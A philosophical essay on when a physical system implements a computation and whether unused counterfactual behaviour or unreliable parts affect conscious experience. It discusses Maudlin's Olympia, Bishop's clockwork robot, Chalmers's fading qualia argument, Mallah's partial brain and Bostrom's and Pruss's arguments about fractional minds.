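The rules can also exclude too much. On a screen with one lit pixel, the pixel's row and column both depend on the state of the whole screen, so Mallah's rules would not count them as independent, even though they are clearly different features. Mallah makes an exception for such cases because swapping the columns leaves the row unchanged. He proposes a further exception for structure that comes from how parts control one another, and warns that we must check that trivial systems don't then qualify. With or without the exceptions, the test gives only a yes-or-no result.

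Anderson and Piccinini's (2024) "robust mapping account" is close to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subsystems must have physical states for every value of every variable, and the physical transitions must match the computational ones. Each physical state must also be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to. The warming rock fails because its temperature indicates how many flips between 0 and 1 have already happened, while a bare 0 or 1 doesn't. The scale should fail for the same reason, since positions 17 and 19 indicate different inputs but both map to "prime".

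Anderson and Piccinini's condition is also yes-or-no, but it would be easy to turn into a scale. If all 256 combinations of weights are equally likely, the pointer gives 8 bits of information about them, and the answer "prime" or "not prime" gives about 0.74 bits on average. The mapping therefore has about 7.3 bits of excess information, while an ideal three-switch machine's mapping has none. Some tolerance is probably necessary anyway, because the voltages in most real wires carry some information about the past.

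Shagrir describes a gate with three voltage levels about which these two accounts seem to disagree. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle otherwise. If only high counts as 1, this is an "and" gate. If middle and high both count as 1, it is an "or" gate. Neither mapping is contrived, and both meet Chalmers's conditions. Mallah's variant accepts both, because each computational value covers one unbroken range. Anderson and Piccinini's condition seems to reject both. In the "and" gate, for example, one can infer from a low output that both inputs were 0, but one cannot infer this from the value 0 alone. On their account, the device would be only a three-valued gate.

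The difference could affect how many minds there are. Shagrir argues that a machine built from such gates could implement two equally complex automata at once. It might implement the same mind twice, with one instance experiencing a red wall and the other a blue one. He takes this as a reason to doubt that computation is sufficient for a mind, whereas Chalmers accepts that one physical object can have several minds. Excluding false implementations therefore doesn't guarantee that only one computation is left.

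### Simplicity, function and degrees of naturalness

*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) ranks rival interpretations of the same system by their simplicity. An interpretation has to map physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and the machine's inputs to interventions on the system, while preserving the machine's counterfactuals. Millhouse prefers the interpretation with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The ranking has no obvious point at which an interpretation becomes too complicated to count.

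The scale scores worse on simplicity as a prime tester than as an adder, because the adder's mapping just reads the number off the pointer. But the difference is only a few lines of code. It would hardly increase with eighty weights instead of eight, although testing an eighty-digit binary number for primality takes much more work. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, not its running time, so a short mapping can still do all the computing. A simplicity requirement is better at ruling out a counter mapped to the states of a simulated brain, because that mapping would have to contain the whole simulation.

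Piccinini instead appeals to what a device and its parts are for, and treats a computing system as a mechanism with the function of computing. Shagrir explains that, on this view, the system's inputs and outputs depend on the task it performs in its surroundings. In an animal, the inputs might be the effects of sensory receptors on the nervous system, and the outputs might be the nervous system's effects on muscle fibres. Miłkowski (2011) also favours a mechanistic approach. He largely agrees with Chalmers about structure but thinks Chalmers pays too little attention to what is actually implemented.

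An ordinary scale's function is to weigh things, and no part of it has the function of finding primes, so it fails this yes-or-no test. If we add electrical contacts at the 54 prime-numbered positions and connect them to a lamp, the new device passes. It tests for primes, by a crude method, because the contacts now do what only the mapping did before. Mallah's rules give the same result if we take the lamp as the output, since a lit lamp doesn't show which prime is on the scale.

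Functions are harder to use in a theory of pain. If a part's function depends on why someone built it or how it evolved, two physically identical computers could differ in whether they are in pain. Shagrir makes the related point that if an automaton produces a mind only when it interacts with the right external events, implementing the automaton is not sufficient for a mind. Sprevak would rather restrict what the parts of a computer represent, but he admits this brings further challenges. A computationalist would at least have to explain representation without assuming a mind that does the representing.

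According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Godfrey-Smith observed that Chalmers was already moving towards mechanistic explanation when he required causal relations between separately located parts. Mechanisms can be more or less natural, and implementations may range gradually from good to contrived. A switch that is on above a certain voltage and off below it is at the good end. We could then count two separate voltage ranges as on, then ten, and so on until the groupings are as scattered as the prime-numbered positions on the scale. No particular step seems to turn a real implementation into a false one.

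This gradient is different from reliability, because the scale gives the right answer every time under a contrived mapping, while a switch that follows its rule 95% of the time makes errors under a natural one. Combining the two into a single degree of implementation would require a way to weigh errors against contrivance, and neither Mallah's rules nor Millhouse's ranking provides one.

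## Whether behaviour that is never triggered can matter to experience

Suppose someone gives the three-switch machine an extra contact that would turn A on if B and C were both off. On the cycle that starts from 001, B and C are never both off, so the contact stays open and the machine goes through the same five states as before. But from 000 it would now go to 101 instead of 001, and from 100 it would go to 110 instead of 010, so under Chalmers's definition it no longer implements the original computation.

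That hardly matters for three switches, but it does for a computation that is sufficient for a toothache. If someone adds a contact like this one to a much larger machine running such a computation, a computationalist who accepts the definition has to say that the toothache may stop because of a contact that never closes. Dropping the requirement about counterfactual behaviour would avoid this, but then the computationalist could no longer rule out toothaches in the warming rock.

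### Maudlin's lazy machine

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) asks how little a machine could do and still be conscious. He starts with an ordinary clockwork computer called Klara, which runs a program supposed to be sufficient for a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, with a full trough standing for 1 and an empty one for 0. At each step, Klara's internal state and the contents of the current trough determine whether Klara fills or empties that trough, which trough it visits next, and which state it enters.

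If we know the troughs' starting states, we can work out in advance which ones Klara will visit, and Maudlin lines them up in that order. If Klara visits a trough twice, he puts a second trough in the later position and connects the two with a pipe that keeps their contents the same. An arm that moves along the row can then replace Klara. It fills the troughs that Klara would have filled, using a hose, and knocks open the drains of those that Klara would have emptied. The arm makes all the right changes in the right order, but it would make them regardless of what the troughs contained. Like the rotating drum that moved the three switches, it isn't computing anything of interest.

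Restoring the counterfactual behaviour takes a lot of machinery but almost no activity. Maudlin attaches a float to each trough and latches it at the expected water level. The arm releases the latch as it passes, and the float moves only if the water is at a different level. If it moves, it pulls a chain that removes a block of wood from the gears of a spare copy of Klara. This copy has been frozen in the state that the program would have reached at that step. The arm stops and the copy takes over. There is one copy for every step, and another to carry on after the arm reaches the end. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia.

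Olympia responds correctly to any arrangement of water in the troughs. When the troughs start out as expected, however, only an arm moves over the troughs, while a vast amount of clockwork beside it stays still.

Maudlin argues that a computationalist must give up at least one of three assumptions. If running the right program on the right input is sufficient for a toothache, Olympia has one. If an experience requires a nontrivial computation, the arm alone doesn't have a toothache. But the physical activity is the same with and without the spare copies, and it seems that two systems with the same physical activity over a period should have the same experiences during it.

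Maudlin also describes smaller changes, since removing so much machinery might seem bound to change something. Someone could hang a thin metal plate between the gears of each copy, touching nothing, so that the gears would jam if the wooden block ever came out. Or the chains could rust a little more with each run, until they would snap if a float pulled them. The toothache would have to stop on the run when the chains became too weak, although Olympia would do nothing different.

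Maudlin says that, for all anyone knows, troughs and hoses could have toothaches, so the argument does not depend on a feeling that water and clockwork are the wrong materials for experience.

A computationalist could reply that if the counterfactual behaviour differs, the physical processes must differ too. Maudlin answers with a pinball table. If we remove some pins that the ball never goes near, it follows the same path for the same reasons, even though removing them would change its path after some other launches. He applies the point to brains. Suppose two recordings of a person's brain show every neuron firing in the same pattern, but between the recordings someone cut a connection that played no part in either. Researchers would surely infer that the person had the same experience both times. The computationalist has to consider that the person might have been conscious only the first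 time.

Olympia itself may not trouble someone who accepts Mallah's stricter rules for implementation. The arm's position shows which step the run has reached, and therefore what the earlier troughs contained. The rules don't allow a machine's state to reveal so much about its past. But they don't solve the problem raised by the extra contact, because A, B and C are three real switches that respond to each other.

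In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle (1993) replies that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. This is similar to Schweizer's distinction between instantiating a whole formalism and performing one run of it. If experience depends only on the run, the idle copies don't matter, but we then need another reason to deny that the rock performs the same computation.

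Maudlin thinks counterfactual behaviour is relevant. In a story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, the neurons of a brain are scattered across the universe, each with a cartridge that makes it fire at the right moments. A computationalist can deny that these neurons still run a program, since none of them would respond if another failed to fire. Maudlin counts this in favour of looking at program structure, but adds that the parts must also act on each other during the experience. Running a program could then be necessary but not sufficient for a mind.

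### From silicon neurons to a clockwork robot

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines replacing a brain piece by piece to argue that experience depends only on functional organisation, the pattern of causal interaction between a system's parts. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) Suppose this is false, and a silicon copy of Chalmers's brain would experience nothing. We could then replace his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to their inputs exactly as the neurons did. At the start, he is at a noisy basketball game with a throbbing headache, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. After the last replacement, he would experience nothing.

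If replacing a person's neurons with chips eventually removed his experience, that experience would have to either vanish suddenly or fade along the way. If it vanished suddenly, swapping one neuon back and forth could switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that. If it faded, there would be a halfway system, which Chalmers calls Joe. Perhaps Joe sees pale pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. But he still raves about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, because his parts interact just as the original neurons did. Joe would then be rational but wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks it is much more plausible that the chips make no difference to experience.

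Searle imagined that someone in Joe's position might realise in horror that they were going blind while their voice went on describing a red object. Chalmers replies that Joe could not realise this, because his remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before. Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's. Bostrom objects instead that the quantity of an experience could fall while its quality stayed the same.

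Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, turns the argument against computationalism. He imagines a robot that looks at a red square and keeps reporting its colour. Its program has the functional organisation of a conscious system, so we suppose that it vividly experiences red. Because the input never changes, the robot always takes the same path at each branch in the program. Bishop deletes the unused alternatives one by one, until the robot simply goes through a fixed series of states.

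If the three-switch machine with a button starts at 001 and nobody presses the button, it uses only five of its sixteen rows, and we could delete the other eleven without affecting the run. Bishop argues that if the robot's experience changed during such a series of deletions, that experience would depend on transitions that never occur. He concludes that the clockwork robot sees red just as vividly as the original. But Putnam's construction can match a fixed series of states to any open physical system, so a rock would see red too. Bishop finds this unacceptable and rejects functionalism.

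Brian Tomasik gives a more familiar version on his website, Reducing Suffering. Suppose a complex Python program is conscious when it runs on a certain input. Since we know the input, we can write the resulting values of the variables directly into the program. Many of its if-then tests will then always have the same result, so we can delete the branches that never run. The shorter program performs roughly the same operations on this input as the original, except that it skips some of the tests, but it is less conscious if counterfactual behaviour matters.

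For this to be a fair test, we must remove only the unused branches. If the program adds two numbers already written into it, we could replace the addition with its result, and by repeating this we could reduce the program to one that only prints its final output. Someone who thinks that only the operations actually performed matter can accept removing the branches and still object to removing the additions.

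In *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, Chrisley (2006) objects that Bishop's argument proves too much. Causal explanations routinely appeal to what would have happened in other circumstances. If they couldn't, computational states couldn't explain anything, not even what computers do. Chrisley also argues that two systems can't differ in their counterfactual behaviour without differing in some actual property. The altered three-switch machine, for example, contains an extra piece of metal. This is a good answer to the charge that computationalists appeal to something non-physical, but it doesn't explain why a piece of metal that does nothing during a toothache should affect the toothache.

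### Beliefs, dispositions and inputs that stay blank

Chalmers replies to Bishop that the robot isn't like Joe. Joe is implausible because his beliefs are intact but wrong. Turning a system into clockwork plausibly destroys its beliefs bit by bit, and if its experiences disappear along with them, the system isn't left with false beliefs about vivid colours. He adds that it is hard to see how *any* physical property can affect consciousness, so the difficulty isn't specific to counterfactual behaviour.

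Bishop had tried to block this kind of reply. Suppose the memory that stores the robot's camera image gets stuck on a red square. The robot will now report red whatever is in front of it, but its program reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same. Chalmers answers that this robot is like a blind person, whose internal processes would still respond to each other in the right ways, whereas the clockwork robot has lost those internal responses too.

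This seems to deal with the broken camera, but Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment* describes a case it doesn't cover. Mallah restates Bishop's argument in terms of components, replacing them one at a time with parts that only go through a predetermined series of states. We could replace the visual areas and leave alone the areas responsible for beliefs. The belief areas would keep their counterfactual behaviour and receive their usual signals, so the system should still believe that it sees bright red. If the replaying parts produce no visual experience, the system is as wrong about its experience as Joe is. Mallah also notes that opponents of functionalism can borrow Chalmers's reply. They can say that silicon chips gradually destroy a person's beliefs while preserving the person's behaviour, in which case the original fading qualia argument also fails.

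Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes to define implementation by dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways, like the tendency of glass to break when something hits it. The activity of computing then depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. A system can run a program on some inputs but not others, and what it would have done with the others doesn't affect whether it is running the program on the current input. Olympia's idle machinery, which includes the spare copies, metal plates and rusty chains, should therefore make no difference. The rotating drum doesn't seem to implement the computation, because the drum moves the switches and their own settings don't dispose them to do anything.

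It is hard to ignore all unused responses, however. The extra contact changes A's rule from "on if B and C are both on" to "on if B and C match". The two rules give the same results throughout the cycle, and we can tell which one A follows only by considering what it would do with B and C both off. During the single step from 011 to 111, A also behaves just like a switch that turns on regardless of what B and C are doing. Klein could reply that the difference between the first two rules doesn't matter on this run, but if none of these differences matter, we are almost back to matching sequences of states. A dispositional account therefore has to count some dispositions that the run never exercises, and specify which ones.

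Mallah deals with some of these cases by changing what counts as part of the computer. A normal computer might have an external monitor that stores a list of the states the computer is supposed to go through. The monitor would force the computer back if it departed from the list, but the computer never does, so the monitor never intervenes. The combined system has the wrong counterfactual behaviour, because it would return to the listed states even if the program required different ones. Yet the computer itself is physically the same as one without a monitor.

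Mallah leaves the monitor out of the mapping and treats anything it does as an input, which has no effect on this run. The computer then implements a computation with an extra input, which is so closely related to the original that it presumably produces the same experience. We can likewise treat the extra contact as an input to A that stays off. As long as it is off, all eight rows are correct. Mallah also accepts computers that would halt in certain circumstances, for instance because a fuse would blow.

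But this works only if a working computer remains when we leave out the troublesome part. Without Olympia's spare copies, only the arm remains. In this case, Mallah accepts that idle machinery can matter to consciousness. He points out that the laws of motion still apply to a part when the forces on it cancel out, so even an idle part has if-then properties. Maudlin could agree and still ask why these properties should affect a toothache that is happening now.

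It is also unclear which computations are closely related. Mallah describes a row of switches that happens to show the right answer to a calculation. Someone might claim that it would have shown the right answer for other inputs too, if a person had read them and set the switches accordingly, though no such person is coming. Mallah says this trivial system isn't closely related to one that really does the calculation. That seems obviously right, but he gives no general test for telling the two kinds of case apart.

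### A brain with parts missing

In his main answer to Bishop, Mallah rejects an assumption behind both replacement arguments, that a person's experience can't have changed if they can't notice any change. He imagines removing parts of a brain instead of replacing them. Whenever a missing part would have sent a signal to the rest of the brain, something outside supplies the same signal. This might happen through extraordinary luck, or because someone has predicted what the parts of an artificial brain would do. The remaining parts work exactly as they would have in the whole brain.

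The person's experience can't stay the same as neurons are removed, because the last few neurons are too simple to support it. Removing one particular neuron is also unlikely to make it all vanish. Mallah concludes that less and less of it remains. The remaining brain can't detect the loss, because whatever still happens in it is unchanged.

He illustrates this with a person who adds 23 and 45 in their head, an example that doesn't rely on any particular theory of how brains do arithmetic. The intact brain gets 68 and notes that it didn't need to carry a one. Suppose we then remove the parts that deal with the units and supply the signals they would have sent. The remaining brain works out that 2 plus 4 is 6, and it still notes that it didn't need to carry a one. It believes it has added two two-digit numbers, but it knows nothing about 3 plus 5 being 8. In the same way, a brain that had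 lost its visual areas but kept its higher-order beliefs would be wrongly convinced that it could see.

If this is possible, a rational person can still be wrong about their own experience. Mallah adds that people rarely notice how little detail they see away from the centre of their vision.

We can now fill the gaps with parts that supply the right signals but can't support any experience, without affecting the remaining brain. For a computationalist, Bishop's replaying parts are of this kind, so the robot's experience shrinks as they spread and is gone by the time they have replaced all the original parts. A computationalist can therefore consistently reject Bishop's conclusion, but it is still strange that unused transitions should matter at all.

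Computationalists also can no longer use the fading qualia argument. Someone who thinks that only neurons can support experience can say that Chalmers's chips are just fillers, and that Joe has whatever experience his remaining neurons produce. Mallah accepts this consequence.

The brain that adds only the tens has a partial experience, one with less content. The parts that handle the tens still work normally, so there is no reason for the thought that 2 plus 4 is 6 to dim as Joe's reds did. A fractional experience would instead be a smaller quantity of the whole thought that 23 plus 45 is 68. Mallah allows that the remaining experience might become "fuzzy", but his argument doesn't depend on that.

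It is less clear what a partial pain would be. A dental patient could stop hearing the drill and still feel the ache, since different parts of the brain process them. But the ache itself has no separate parts to lose. Maudlin describes the perception of a pain as a single, unified occurrence. If that is right, half of the neurons behind an ache might produce no ache at all. A brain's total experience could then shrink gradually, as Mallah says, even though each simple component disappeared suddenly.

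### Removing half of the counterfactual behaviour

There are two ways to remove half of a system's counterfactual behaviour, and their results can be quite different. One is to replace half of the system's parts with parts that only replay the right outputs. Suppose we do this to a simulation of the dental patient's brain, and the half we replace includes all the parts that deal with sound. On Mallah's view, the patient feels the ache and believes that they can hear the drill, but doesn't hear it. Klein's account seems to imply the same, since the replaying parts don't compute anything. Maudlin's principle about identical activity doesn't apply, because these parts no longer respond to their neighbours, but his demand for active causal connections also suggests that something is lost. Chalmers would expect some beliefs and experiences to disappear, though we can't work out how much of each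 from his reply to Bishop. Only Bishop's reasoning implies that the patient still hears everything, if the original simulation did.

Alternatively, we could keep every part but remove half of the unused responses, for example by adding thousands of contacts like the one on switch A. Nothing that happens during the run would change, including how the parts act on each other. For Maudlin and Bishop, the experience should therefore be unchanged. The same is probably true for Klein, as long as the removed responses don't help determine which computation is running. Under Chalmers's definition, the system no longer implements the original computation, but it might still implement another one sufficient for much the same experience.

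The partial-brain argument gives little guidance here, because no part of the brain is missing. If Mallah can treat all the contacts as inputs that stay off, the patient has the whole experience. If he can't, we don't know whether the ache or the sound of the drill would disappear first. Tomasik believes consciousness is something we attribute to physical systems, so for him there is no hidden fact to discover. He would give less weight to the claim that this system runs the patient's program, and how much less is up to us. None of these accounts gives a reason to think the patient would have half the quantity of the same toothache, with the ache and the drill as vivid as before.

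## Computers with unreliable parts and Bostrom's fractional minds

Unreliable hardware provides a better argument for fractional experience. Bostrom approaches it by asking the simpler question of whether there are two experiences or only one when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. He argues that there are two, a thesis he calls Duplication. The rival view, Unification, is that there is only one.

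Bostrom's main reason for rejecting Unification is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so its pain would give us no reason to avoid copying it. If the universe is also infinite, as he thinks likely, random processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nothing we did could cause any additional pain.

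Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence. In an infinite universe, a few unlucky observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 K when it is really 2.7 K. Far more observers get 2.7 K, which is why we can trust our own reading. If identical experiences counted only once, the experience of reading 2.7 K would be no more common than that of reading 3.1 K. Bostrom accepts that a defender of Unification might block these conclusions in some other way, but he expects the result to be less natural.

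### Splitting a computer in two

Suppose a computer made of copper wires runs a program that produces a mind, and we split it lengthwise into two computers that run the same program. For each wire, we first imagine a plane along its length, then insert a thin insulating sheet there, and finally pull the halves apart. We do the same for the memory registers and logic gates. If Duplication is true, there are two minds at the end. Imagining a plane can't create a second mind, and moving insulated halves apart shouldn't either, so Bostrom infers that the second mind appears when we insert the insulation.

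But no current was crossing the plane, so the insulation only changes what would have happened if something had blocked one half of the wire. Without the insulation, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the other half. Bostrom concludes that something like counterfactual dependence helps determine how many minds there are.

We can add the insulation gradually in two ways. If we insulate one component after another, the first few make no difference, since a single logic gate is too simple to have an experience. Once the doubled section is large enough to produce part of the experience by itself, there is a complete second copy of that part. A simulated dental patient might then have two aches but only one experience of the drill. We could also insulate every component at once, but imperfectly, so that each signal has some chance of crossing. No part of the experience is then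 more separate than any other. Bostrom wonders whether we should say that there are 1.78 experiences. He points out that a single computer with unreliable parts raises the same problem, even for someone who rejects Duplication.

### Three lucky runs

An AND gate should output 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bostrom imagines one that follows this rule 95% of the time and otherwise picks its output at random. If the random choice is a fair coin flip, the gate is right 97.5% of the time, because half of its random outputs are correct. A computer built from such gates will usually make errors when it runs a long program. Bostrom is interested in the rare run in which it happens to go through the same states as a perfect computer.

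We can think of each gate as a reliable core with a chance device that sometimes disables it. In one kind of lucky run, the devices never disable any of the cores. Bostrom applies Klein's dispositional account and judges that the computer implements the program, since every gate has the right disposition and its output results from that disposition. In another kind, some gates malfunction but happen to give the right output. These gates lack the right disposition when they malfunction, so Bostrom says that the computer only mimics the program.

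Most long runs that match the correct outputs still include malfunctions. Over 100 operations, all the outputs are right with probability 0.975^100, or about 8%, but all the cores work with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Only about 7% of the matching runs therefore contain no malfunctions, and the average matching run contains between two and three. Over 1,000 operations, the share without malfunctions falls to about five in a trillion. A program for a mind would need far more operations than that, so almost every matching run on these gates would include malfunctions.

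Bostrom's verdict on those runs seems too harsh. If a billion operations go properly and a coin flip supplies the right output in one more, the coin flip seems unlikely to remove a whole toothache. Mallah's argument about missing brain parts suggests instead that the malfunctioning gate briefly contributes nothing and the rest of the experience is unaffected. Either way, each malfunction happens at a particular place and time, so we can at least ask which part of the experience it affects.

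In Bostrom's last case, the gates are probabilistic by nature, so there is no core to disable. Such an AND gate outputs 1 with probability 0.99 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 0 with probability 0.99. In a lucky run, every gate gives the more likely output. There is no further fact about whether a gate was working on a particular occasion.

He then considers a series of computers, from one with perfect gates to one whose gates ignore their inputs and give random outputs. All of them happen to go through the same run. His argument about the computers in between has five premises:

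1. The computer with perfect gates implements the program and has the experience.
2. Computers very close to it also implement the program, because real computers do, and their parts are not perfectly reliable.
3. The computer with random gates does not implement the program and has no experience.
4. In each computer in between, all the parts are equally unreliable, so either every fragment of the experience occurs or none does.
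5. It is implausible that making the gates infinitesimally less reliable would at some point remove the whole experience.

The experience can't lose its content bit by bit if no fragment can disappear without the others, and it can't vanish all at once if there is no cut-off. Bostrom concludes that experience must come in degrees that make no difference to how it feels, and proposes that these are degrees of quantity. A computer partway along the series might produce 0.85 of a mind. He mentions that it may instead be indeterminate whether the program runs, but thinks we could still adopt fractional numbers to describe such cases more precisely.

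The contrast with gates that have cores is puzzling. A gate whose core works 98% of the time, and which flips a fair coin otherwise, is right 99% of the time, just like the gate that is probabilistic by nature, so the two can't be told apart by their inputs and outputs. Yet on a lucky run, Bostrom's reasoning implies a fraction of a mind for one, and either a whole mind or none for the other. The distinction might not apply to real hardware. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the exact state of a gate and its surroundings determines every output, and no gate is probabilistic by nature.

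Bostrom's explanation of fractions also depends on Duplication, because it compares a smaller quantity of pain to a smaller number of people in pain. If Unification is true, a second person with exactly the same pain doesn't add to the quantity of pain, so the comparison fails. An opponent of Duplication still has to explain what happens in an unreliable computer, but can't use Bostrom's explanation.

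### Fading without a change in quality

Bostrom uses fractional experience to challenge Chalmers's fading qualia argument. If Joe's experience fades as chips replace his neurons, he might have a smaller quantity of the same bright red experience, rather than seeing pale pink while believing that he sees bright red. Things would look the same to him, so he wouldn't be overlooking a change. Bostrom concludes only that this argument fails to show that silicon brains have experience, not that they lack it.

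Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, objects that we need to know what happens at the end of the series. If the experience keeps its quality however far its quantity falls, the fully silicon robot is conscious, as Chalmers claims. If the experience keeps its quality until the last step, it then disappears suddenly. Chalmers had ruled out sudden disappearance, and Bostrom did not dispute this.

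Bostrom seems to have an answer to this. Suppose the quantity of experience equals the share of neurons that remain, and the brain started with a billion of them. Replacing the last neuron then reduces the quantity from a billionth of a unit to zero. The bright red still goes from present to absent, but only when almost none of it is left.

Bostrom's own reasoning raises a more serious difficulty. He derived fractions from a computer whose parts are all equally unreliable, but Joe's brain is a mixture of neurons and chips. If chips can't support experience, he should lose particular fragments of his experience. With chips in his visual areas, for example, he would lose the colours but keep his headache. His experience would then be partial, and Chalmers could again object that Joe is badly wrong about what he sees. Bostrom's reply works better if the chips are spread evenly through the brain,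 but his argument about noisy gates still gives no reason to think that chips would reduce the quantity of experience, since they follow their rules as reliably as the neurons did.

### An exact cut-off in reliability

In *Conscious computers and reliability*, Pruss (2018) describes almost the same series of machines to raise a problem for computationalism. C0 is a conscious computer with perfectly reliable parts. C1 is a copy with slightly less reliable parts, and so on down to C10000, whose parts give completely random outputs. One day, all the machines happen to receive the same inputs and their parts all do the same things. C10000 isn't computing, just as monkeys who happened to type *Hamlet* wouldn't be intelligent authors. C1 must be conscious, since otherwise humans, who aren't perfectly reliable either, wouldn't be. So consciousness ends somewhere between C1 and C10000.

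Pruss thinks intelligence could be vague but consciousness can't be. It follows that there is an exact level of reliability below which a machine isn't conscious, even if it does everything a conscious machine does. He is unsure how bad this is for computationalists. He wouldn't see a problem if the dividing line were natural, but he wonders whether anyone could specify such a line.

A reader of the post objected that falling asleep seems to be a vague transition. Pruss answered that he may be conscious of less and less as he falls asleep, but that at every moment he is either definitely at least a little conscious or definitely not conscious. He added that someone falling asleep passes through different conscious states, whereas each of the machines either computes the same thing as C0, and is therefore in the same conscious state, or computes nothing. Bostrom also sets drowsiness aside,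 because it changes the quality of experience and may or may not change the quantity.

A later version in Pruss's *Functionalism and imperfect reliability* (2019) gives every gate a knob that sets the probability *p* of the right output. At *p* = 0.5, an AND gate's output is a coin flip, and we could equally well call it a NAND gate, which gives the opposite output. Pruss argues that as the knobs turn up from 0.5 to 1, the experience must at some point jump from zero to full intensity. On a computational theory, the intensity of an experience depends on what the machine computes, and all the machines that compute anything relevant compute the same thing.

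Bostrom could agree that consciousness isn't vague and still deny that there is a cut-off, because a fractional number of minds can be exact. He could also agree that the intensity of a pain is the same in every machine that has the pain, since he warns that "intensity" is a misleading word for what varies.

The setting *p* = 0.5 might be the natural dividing line Pruss was looking for, because the inputs make no difference to the outputs at that setting and make some difference at any higher one. Pruss finds it very plausible that a machine just above 0.5 still has no thoughts. Bostrom could reply that it has an extremely small quantity of them.

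### Three formulas for the same machine

In the comments on his 2018 post, Pruss objects that if the degree of consciousness falls continuously to zero, some function must connect it with reliability, and the choice of function seems as arbitrary as the choice of a cut-off. This objection does apply to Bostrom, who says only that the degree would vary smoothly and gives no function.

Suppose each switch in the three-switch machine updates correctly with probability 0.99 at each step. In 100 steps there are 300 switch updates, so the chance that the machine makes no errors is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. Suppose it makes none. Three switches are surely too few for any experience, but we can pretend that a perfect three-switch machine has one unit of experience. There are at least three candidates for how much experience the unreliable machine has.

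The simplest is 2*p* − 1, which measures how much a switch's inputs change its probability of turning on. Switch A turns on with probability 0.99 when it should and 0.01 when it shouldn't, so its value is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

Another candidate comes from information theory. The entropy H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) measures our uncertainty, in bits, about whether a switch will take the correct next value. It is zero for a perfect switch and one bit for a switch that is right half the time. One minus the entropy is the most information that a switch's actual position can carry about its correct position. For *p* = 0.99, this is 0.92 bits.

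We could also use 0.05, the chance of completing the whole run, on the grounds that a system implements a computation only to the extent that we can rely on the system to complete it.

| Reliability of each switch | 2*p* − 1 | 1 − H(*p*) | Chance of 100 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.00000000000002 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
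| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three measures rise smoothly from zero, or nearly zero, to one. To get Bostrom's 0.85 of a mind, the switches would have to be right 92.5% of the time on the first formula, 97.8% on the entropy formula, and 99.95% if we use the chance that the whole run is correct.

The chance of the whole run looks like the worst candidate, because it depends on how much of the run we count. For the first ten steps, it is 0.74. A brief ache would therefore occur in a larger quantity than a long train of thought in the same machine, which conflicts with Bostrom's premise that all the fragments are on a par. We could avoid this by applying the formula only to a single moment of experience, but then we would have to decide how long a moment lasts. We have no similar reason to choose between 2*p* − 1 and one minus the entropy, and the square of either would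 also fit Bostrom's premises.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson also find it unclear what could make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. They don't treat this as a refutation, and say they have never seen a well-developed naturalist argument against fractional subjects. Perhaps a law connecting reliability with experience could be as arbitrary as the physical constants that nobody can derive. Physicists can measure those constants, but no measurement of the machines' behaviour could favour one formula over another, because all the machines in Bostrom's series behave identically on the lucky run, including in any reports they give.

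The choice of formula might still matter to someone whose mind runs on these machines. Bostrom ties the number of minds to both ethics and what observers should believe. Suppose you know that your program has completed the same run on two computers, one perfect and one with gates that are 99% reliable, but you don't know which computer you are on. If your chance of being on each is proportional to the quantity of experience there, you have a 49% chance of being on the unreliable one if it has 0.98 of a mind, and about a 5% chance if it has 0.05.

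A smooth function does avoid a sudden jump, which was Bostrom's reason for wanting one. On arbitrariness, though, Pruss seems to be right.

### Chances that never come up

Bostrom and Pruss both assume that the random machine has no experience, although its parts do exactly what the perfect machine's parts do. Someone who thinks that experience depends only on actual events would reject this assumption, and would then have no change in experience across the series to explain. Heath White took this view in a comment on Pruss's 2019 post, and thought the series of machines was a good reason to reject computational theories of experience, though not of thought. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* cites a weaker demand by Fekete and Edelman, that anyone who says experience depends on unrealised potential should explain how.

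*On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"*, an essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, discusses an example from Derek Shiller. A person stands next to a bomb that has a high chance of exploding each millisecond and vaporizing the person's brain, but by luck it never explodes. If the chance is 50% each millisecond, the probability that the brain survives one second is about 10^−301. By that measure the brain is extremely unreliable, yet it is very hard to believe that the person is unconscious or has only 10^−301 of an experience.

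Bostrom could compare the bomb to a chance device that never disables a gate. The neurons keep their dispositions, so the person is fully conscious. The same answer seems to work for another of Shiller's cases, in which tiny bombs sit inside the person's synapses. But suppose the synapses themselves have the same chance of exploding because of what they are made of. Bostrom's reasoning about gates that are probabilistic by nature would imply only a fraction of a mind. It is hard to see why a pain should depend on whether the danger comes from a bomb in the synapse or from the synapse itself.

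The essay cites sport, driving and combat as evidence for the intuition that the bystander is conscious. In these activities, events in the surroundings could change what happens in people's brains at any moment, yet people remember being conscious. This evidence doesn't bear on whether experience can be fractional, because a smaller quantity of the same experience would leave the same memories.

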